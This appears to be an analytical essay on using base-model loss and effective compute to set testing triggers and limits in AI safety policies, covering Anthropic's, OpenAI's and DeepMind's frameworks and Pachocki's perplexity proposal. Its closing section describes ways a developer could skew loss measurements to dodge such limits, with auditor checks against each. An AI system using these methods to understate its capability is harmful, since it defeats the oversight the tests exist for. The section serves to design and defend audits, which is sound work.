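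Mowshowitz also questions whether lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. Loss, ability and post-training all improved over time, so loss and ability would be correlated even if the link between them were weak. Thirteen models from one company aren't enough to separate the effect of loss from that of post-training. A better test would be to give base models with different losses the same post-training and compare the results.

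Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer at GPT-4o, from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000. If the newer tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 3 per cent fewer tokens (an invented figure), GPT-4's 0.91 would be 0.94 on the newer scale. The uncorrected series would then understate the improvement by 0.03, more than a year's progress at the slow rate. This could make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it can't explain the steep fall afterwards unless the tokenizer changed again. Suleyman suggests that developers may need to report bits per byte, which would remove the problem.

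Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, thinks it possible but unlikely, and adds that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. Random sampling is a poor explanation for the bend, because every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect them all. But the set is also narrow, because it is small and comes from one company. If OpenAI trained on a higher proportion of code in 2026, or on more code like its own engineers', the loss would fall faster than general ability rose.

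Pachocki concedes part of this in a footnote. He says that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and that general text would still help compare them with modern models. He chose OpenAI's code because the company relies on it most. A second series on ordinary prose would show whether the acceleration extends beyond code.

### Gains that base-model loss misses

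Evaluators measure the loss of a base model before reinforcement learning, so nothing learned in that stage can affect the result. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as the compute for reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold.

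A finished model's loss is a poor measure of its capability. Post-training moves probability away from ordinary text and towards the answers the developer wants, so a finished model often predicts web pages or novels worse than its base model does. Its measured effective compute could therefore fall even as it became more useful.

Held-out loss also misses what a model gains from reasoning longer when it is used, because it scores each token of a fixed text without letting the model think first. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure, since chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Loss misses the gains from tools for the same reason. For example, Toolformer's calculator and search engine don't help it predict the next word of a novel.

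Whether the measure captures the gain from distillation depends on when the distillation happens. If a student learns from a teacher's predictions on ordinary text during pretraining, its loss falls and the measure captures the gain. If the developer instead fine-tunes a finished base model on a stronger model's worked solutions, the student may become much better at mathematics, but the base model's loss doesn't change. DeepSeek released students trained this second way in 2025, using base models from the Qwen and Llama families. Developers can also add worked solutions to the pretraining data. The base model then has some of the ability that would otherwise come from post-training, but its loss on held-out prose may barely change.

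In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Their method resembles the compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues. They used benchmark scores of models without reasoning training to estimate how performance rises with pretraining compute, then estimated how much more compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model.

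The factor of ten is an estimate for particular benchmarks, mainly in mathematics and science, where reasoning helps most. On a test of obscure facts, the factor could be close to one. Part of the gain also comes from reasoning models using far more compute for each answer, which the estimate leaves out. The estimate also describes an early generation of reasoning models, and by 2026 developers had scaled up reinforcement learning well beyond that level.

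Multiplying a loss-based figure for effective compute by ten to allow for reasoning is unreliable, because the gain can vary by task. If a base model has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, its finished version might match a 10²⁶ FLOP base model on competition mathematics but only a 10²⁵ FLOP one on recalling facts, so no single figure would describe both.

### Matching on task scores

An evaluator could avoid these omissions by matching models on task scores instead of loss. Task scores reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, and also those of longer reasoning and tools if the evaluator allows them.

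Small reference models score at chance on difficult tasks, as Du and colleagues found, so the benchmark-score curve is flat where reference runs are affordable. Xiao and colleagues, who proposed the "densing law" in 2024, dealt with this problem by using loss as an intermediate step. They trained small reference models and fitted one curve from model size to the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and a second, S-shaped curve from that loss to the benchmark score. Reading both curves backwards converts a model's score into an effective number of parameters, which is the size a reference model would need to get the same score. Dividing this by the model's actual number of parameters gives its capacity density.

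Capacity density is the parameter-count equivalent of a compute multiplier. It has doubled every three to four months among the best open models, but it rises when a developer trains a small model for longer, which takes more compute. It also has every weakness of the benchmarks used to calculate it. For example, training on text that resembles the test questions will raise a model's density more than its general ability.

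The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one of them. It builds on the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and gives each model an ability A and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a. The expected score s is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(A − d)))

Models tested on different benchmarks can share one scale if enough of the benchmarks overlap. The index contains no reference recipe, so an evaluator would still have to train reference models and test them on the same benchmarks to estimate effective compute from it.

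The formula also shows how saturation and noise affect task scores. A small error δs in the score causes an error in the estimated ability of about

δA ≈ δs / (a·s(1 − s))

If 2 per cent of a benchmark's answers are marked wrongly, the resulting error in A is nearly nine times as large for a model that scores 97 per cent as for one that scores 50 per cent. Chance errors from a limited number of questions grow less, because scores near the top also vary less from sample to sample. For n independent questions, the standard error of A is

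1 / (a·√(n·s(1 − s)))

which is about three times as large at 97 per cent as at 50 per cent, and five times as large at 99 per cent. An evaluator can avoid this by replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones, but the scale then depends on the few models that took both.

METR's estimates already have this problem. Lee reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold difference, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and too few remained to determine where it would fail. Loss measurements are far more precise, with an error of about 15 per cent in the earlier worked example. But they also lose precision near the floor, so using loss only delays saturation.

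Neither loss nor Epoch's index has a natural unit of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares Epoch's index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each point, and loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not linearly. The post adds that people choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so if two benchmark-based measures speed up together, the cause could be a shared artefact.

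A given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed number of points on a capability index, so the two measures can give different estimates of acceleration. The loss of OpenAI's base models has been falling seven times as fast as before. Anthropic's models have been rising on Epoch's index about twice as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, according to a METR study that Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The companies may have progressed at different rates, but even at a single company, loss could fall seven times as fast while the index rose only twice as fast.

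Effective compute at least has a meaningful unit, because a tenfold increase always means the reference recipe would need ten times as much compute, even if ability improves a lot at one point on the scale and only a little at another. For a base model, loss is a better basis for the figure than task scores because it is precise and hard to inflate with benchmark-like training data. For a finished model, the evaluator should also report task scores separately, along with the tools and the amount of reasoning the model was allowed.

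## What a rule based on effective compute must specify and how it can be checked

Anthropic has come closest to writing a rule based on effective compute. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to run its full set of tests for dangerous abilities whenever a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. Either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting met that condition. Other models needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, ordered it.

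### The fourfold trigger

In a footnote, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to the improvement from training a baseline model with K times the compute. It planned to track this during pretraining, using a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might switch to another measure.

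The footnote doesn't specify the baseline recipe, the datasets, their weights or how to combine them. These choices can matter almost as much as the trigger. For model Q in the earlier example, the two ways of combining prose and code with equal weights gave results that differed by a factor of three.

It also doesn't explain how to treat overtrained models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it stated that the model did not reach the fourfold threshold relative to the earlier Claude 3 Opus. Readers who discussed the statement online could not tell how Anthropic had calculated this. In the worked example, matching the loss of the overtrained model with better methods gave an effective compute of 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Multiplying the model's training compute by the tenfold gain from its methods would give 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the last fully tested model was at 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the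 increase is 2.4-fold by matching losses and 4.8-fold by multiplying, so only multiplying would put the model over the fourfold threshold and trigger the tests.

Anthropic measured post-training in calendar months because it had no better metric, but this crude measure may have been the more useful trigger for tests. If OpenAI had followed the same rule from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the calendar trigger would have required five rounds of tests. At the slow rate that METR fitted, the base model's loss fell by only about 0.06 over those almost three years. With an exponent of 0.15 and an irreducible loss of 0.3 to 0.5, that is a two- to threefold increase in effective compute, which is too small to trigger any tests.

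Anthropic's policy measured the increase in effective compute from the last fully tested model, not from the latest release, so small increases added up. This detail is worth copying. Under it, three successive releases that each improve effective compute by a factor of 1.6 amount to a combined factor of 4.1 and trigger the tests.

The other detail is that if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train another with "1x or more" of its effective compute until the security was in place. If the measure is loss, this test needs no reference curve, because "1x or more" means an equal or lower loss. However, Anthropic planned to apply the test during pretraining, when the loss is still higher than it will be after the learning rate decays, so the pause would come too late. A developer can avoid this by copying the unfinished model, letting the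 learning rate decay in a short side run, and measuring the copy's loss.

### What replaced the trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contain no trigger based on effective compute, and none appears in the change notes for the versions in between. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it sets no numerical threshold for this.

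The idea still appears in an example in Version 3.4. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when automated research doubles the rate of AI progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and at double the rate it would be 81-fold. The example needs a scale on which ratios are meaningful, but Anthropic does not explain how it would measure the ninefold increase.

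Neither version gives a specific reason for dropping the measure. The general reason for the rewrite was that one company cannot keep overall risk low if its competitors don't take similar precautions. Anthropic also wrote that it could not specify in great detail in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

The first version of the policy included a sixfold buffer, a safety margin between the models Anthropic had tested and a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts in 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. The same difficulty may have counted against the fourfold trigger, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

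The change makes part of the policy harder for outsiders to check. They can see whether a Risk Report appeared within six months, but if Anthropic decides that a new model is not significantly more capable, they have no agreed measurement they can use to dispute that decision.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used effective compute in their early safety frameworks. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Thomas Larsen quotes OpenAI's commitment to run its tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and complains that OpenAI did not define the term. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute.

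Nobody can rank the three rules by strictness without their reference recipes, though OpenAI's looks the strictest and Google DeepMind's the loosest. For example, the improvement that earlier counted as a 4.1-fold increase in effective compute on one reference curve and a 7.1-fold increase on another would trigger a sixfold rule only on the second curve.

Larsen would rather use benchmark scores directly, for example by running the full tests after every 5 per cent improvement on a simple benchmark such as MMLU. This is clearer, but benchmarks saturate, so the rule would need a new benchmark every few years, and someone would have to decide how much improvement on the new benchmark is equivalent to 5 per cent on the old one.

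### Pachocki's proposal and the replies

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He wants the industry to agree on a first limit and then on later ones, but he did not propose a value for the first. Reuters noted that the proposal also doesn't specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it (relayed in International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026).

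Mowshowitz collected many of the early reactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field would agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits and asked other companies to publish theirs. One of her colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz thinks the numbers need not be comparable between companies at first, because the trend within each company matters most. Those trends are enough to track progress, but enforcing a common limit would require comparable numbers.

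In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 work on scaling laws, published the company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and he thinks a complete scheme would have to make up for the drawbacks of basing a limit on it.

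In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on text newer than any of their training data. He then fitted each reasoning model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as a linear function of its base model's loss and the reasoning model's release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The 95 per cent interval for this ratio is 35 to 75 per cent.

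Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if his result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. The slowdown may be smaller than that, because the models he studied come from a period without a limit, when developers could also improve pretraining. Under a limit, developers would probably move people and computing power into post-training, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss. His result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other text. At least for open models, this eases the worry about OpenAI measuring loss only on code.

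### A limit on loss or on effective compute

An inspector doesn't need the reference curve to enforce an absolute limit, because the limit can be stated as a loss. With the published Chinchilla constants, a ban on models above 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute covers the same models as a ban on models with losses below 1.90. Stating the limit in FLOP also has a disadvantage, because refitting the curve changes the loss that the limit corresponds to. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to a loss of about 1.95, so switching to that refit would tighten the limit even if no one had decided to tighten it.

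For a rule about steps, the curve is much more useful. Suppose a rule requires new tests whenever the loss has fallen by 0.05:

| Fall in loss | Step on the published constants | Step on the refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 to 2.15 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.95 to 1.90 | 4.0 | 14 |
| 1.80 to 1.75 | 51 | undefined |

If a rule requires a test after each fixed fall in loss, it allows larger increases in effective compute between tests as models approach the irreducible loss. Pachocki expects the same problem because he thinks smaller gains in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence near that limit. A rule that requires a test after each fourfold increase in effective compute would automatically trigger tests at smaller falls in loss, but the parties would first have to agree on a reference recipe and an irreducible loss. The last column shows how much they could disagree.

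They can make this dispute smaller by converting the step into a loss in advance. If the last fully tested model had a loss of L_last, a K-fold step ends at

L_trigger = E + (L_last − E)·K^(−γ)

For a fourfold step from a loss of 1.95, the trigger is a loss of 1.90 using the published constants and 1.92 using the refit. The two curves still differ, but the parties now only have to agree on a number between 1.90 and 1.92, which they can publish before anyone trains the next model. Checking compliance then takes one measurement of loss, and nobody can reopen the argument about the curve after seeing the result.

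### The case for counting only physical FLOP

A simpler rule would use the training compute itself. In the best-known case for this, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute correlates with capability, that a developer can estimate it before a run begins, and that outsiders can verify it. They recommend it as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny, and warn against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. A commenter on Larsen's post likewise asks why anyone would use effective FLOP when the number of operations in a training run is a simple fact. A rule based on training compute would still have to specify whether to count the compute behind synthetic data and distillation, but it would not require a reference curve or a test text.

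Larsen replies that after a large improvement in algorithms, two models with the same FLOP can differ greatly in capability. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore becomes looser over time. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model trained just below the threshold three years from now will have 27 times the effective compute of one trained just below it today. Larsen adds that neither measure can predict which abilities a model will have. A dangerous ability could appear within a single fourfold step, so the tests have to start well before the level that causes concern.

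The two measures work best together. A rule can use physical FLOP to determine which developers have to measure effective compute, which spares small companies the work, and then use effective compute to determine when those developers have to run their tests. The physical FLOP criterion needs an exception for distilled models, because a student model can gain much of its teacher's ability with little training compute of its own.

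### A minimal specification

| Item | What the rule should fix | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference recipe | Code, data and settings, frozen before the first measurement | Anyone who can rerun small reference models, if the recipe is open; otherwise an auditor with the company's code and data |
| Test text | Domains, weights, version and keeper | The keeper; outsiders can compare a published fingerprint of the files |
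| Unit | Bits per byte, with a rule for document markers | Anyone with the text and the tokenizer |
| Checkpoint | Which version of the model counts | An auditor with the training logs and stored checkpoints |
| Measured loss | Context length and number formats | An auditor who can obtain the base model's probability for every token |
| Curve | Formula, fitting method, grounds for excluding runs, and how far to extrapolate | Anyone with the losses and compute of all reference runs |
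| Trigger | The size of the step and the model it counts from | Anyone with the published losses |
| Uncertainty | How to calculate the interval, and which end decides | Anyone with the losses for each document and the fitting code |
| Post-training | A separate trigger, based on time or task scores | Anyone, for time; an auditor with the finished model, for scores |
| Replacement | When to change the text or the reference, and how long to run both | Anyone, if the developer publishes both series |

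Choosing which checkpoint to measure can be hard because the line between the phases of training can blur, as Pachocki notes. Some developers, for example, finish pretraining with a stage of carefully chosen text, worked solutions and instructions. A sensible rule is to measure the last checkpoint before any reinforcement learning or training on conversations, after the learning rate has fallen to its final value. If the developer mixes such training into the main run, the rule should also require a measurement at the end of the run and use the lower of the two losses.

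The rule also has to say which end of the uncertainty interval decides when the interval includes the trigger. Suppose the estimated step is 3.6, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.9 to 4.6, and the trigger is four. The developer has to run the tests if the upper end decides, but not if the lower end does. The upper end is the better choice for a testing rule, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary round of tests, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month, while a missed trigger leaves a more capable model untested. Using the upper end also gives developers a reason to measure carefully, since a narrower interval means fewer false alarms. If the lower end decided, a developer could put off testing by measuring badly.

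When the text used to measure loss or the reference recipe changes, the developer should first score the last fully tested model on the new scale. For one or two generations, it could calculate the increase in effective compute on both the old and new scales and run the tests if either result reaches the trigger.

The main obstacle to outside checks is that frontier developers seldom let outsiders use a base model. An auditor needs only the probability that the model assigns to each token of the test text, not a copy of the weights. But sending private text to the developer's servers discloses it, and the developer could train on it later. The auditor can instead run the measurement on an isolated machine at the developer's site and erase the text afterwards.

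The auditor also has to know that the machine is running the right model. When the training run ends, the developer can record a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The logs should show that post-training began from the file with that hash.

Anthropic's current arrangements for outside review don't go this far. Under Version 3.4, external reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive a Risk Report with few or no redactions, get some time for follow-up questions, and publish their comments. Anthropic doesn't promise them access to base models or training logs, so they could spot a badly argued estimate of effective compute but could not repeat the measurement. Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, or if the report covers a model above its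 threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. A separate yearly review by a third party covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

### How a developer could skew the result

A company close to a limit wants a low figure for effective compute, unlike one that is advertising its efficiency. Most precautions against contaminated test text guard against losses that are too low, so an auditor enforcing a limit also has to look for losses that are too high, which would understate effective compute.

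A developer can easily raise a model's loss without making the model less useful. Larsen warns that one could make its model do badly on the chosen measure and then claim that effective compute had not grown. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. A subtler change would be enough, such as adding 50 nats to the loss on one token in a thousand, which raises the average loss by 0.05. On the published Chinchilla constants, that would hide a fourfold increase in effective compute that lowered the loss from 1.95 to 1.90.

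An auditor would miss this in the average loss but see it at once in the losses for individual tokens. A model that is too confident or too cautious everywhere is harder to spot, but the auditor can rescale its confidence by a single constant, fitted on other text, and see whether the loss drops. Brief fine-tuning on ordinary text is a more general test, since it should restore predictions that the developer has suppressed. If this lowers the loss much more than it does for reference models, the original loss measurement was too high.

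A developer can also leave text like the test text out of its training data. The loss is then accurate but is weak evidence of the model's other abilities. The auditor should compare the model's training mixture with the previous model's, and measure both models' loss on private text from domains the rule does not name.

Training a model towards the test text lowers its loss and so raises its measured effective compute. Under a rule about steps, which compares each model with an earlier one, a company can use this to make the next step look smaller. Suppose the last fully tested model would have had a loss of 1.95, but extra training on similar text lowered it to 1.93. If its successor has a loss of 1.90 without such training, the step shrinks from 4.0 to 2.4 and the successor avoids the tests. The auditor can catch this by keeping the older model and measuring the loss of both models on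 fresh text.

A company that wants small steps could also choose a reference with a steep curve or a fit with a low irreducible loss. It could try several references and publish only the most convenient one. The best protection is to fix the reference and the fitting code before anyone measures a covered model. The auditor should then ask for every reference run, including failed and excluded ones, refit the curve, and repeat a few of the small runs.

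The simplest way for a developer to get a high loss is to measure an early checkpoint. The developer takes the official measurement while the learning rate is still high, or just before a final stage of training on better text, and then continues training. The logs should show this, because they record the number of tokens, the learning rate and the loss throughout the run. The auditor can compare the token count at the measured checkpoint with the total before post-training, and check that total against the compute that the company's chips supplied. If the records don't match, the auditor should measure the latest stored checkpoint from before post-training and use that result.
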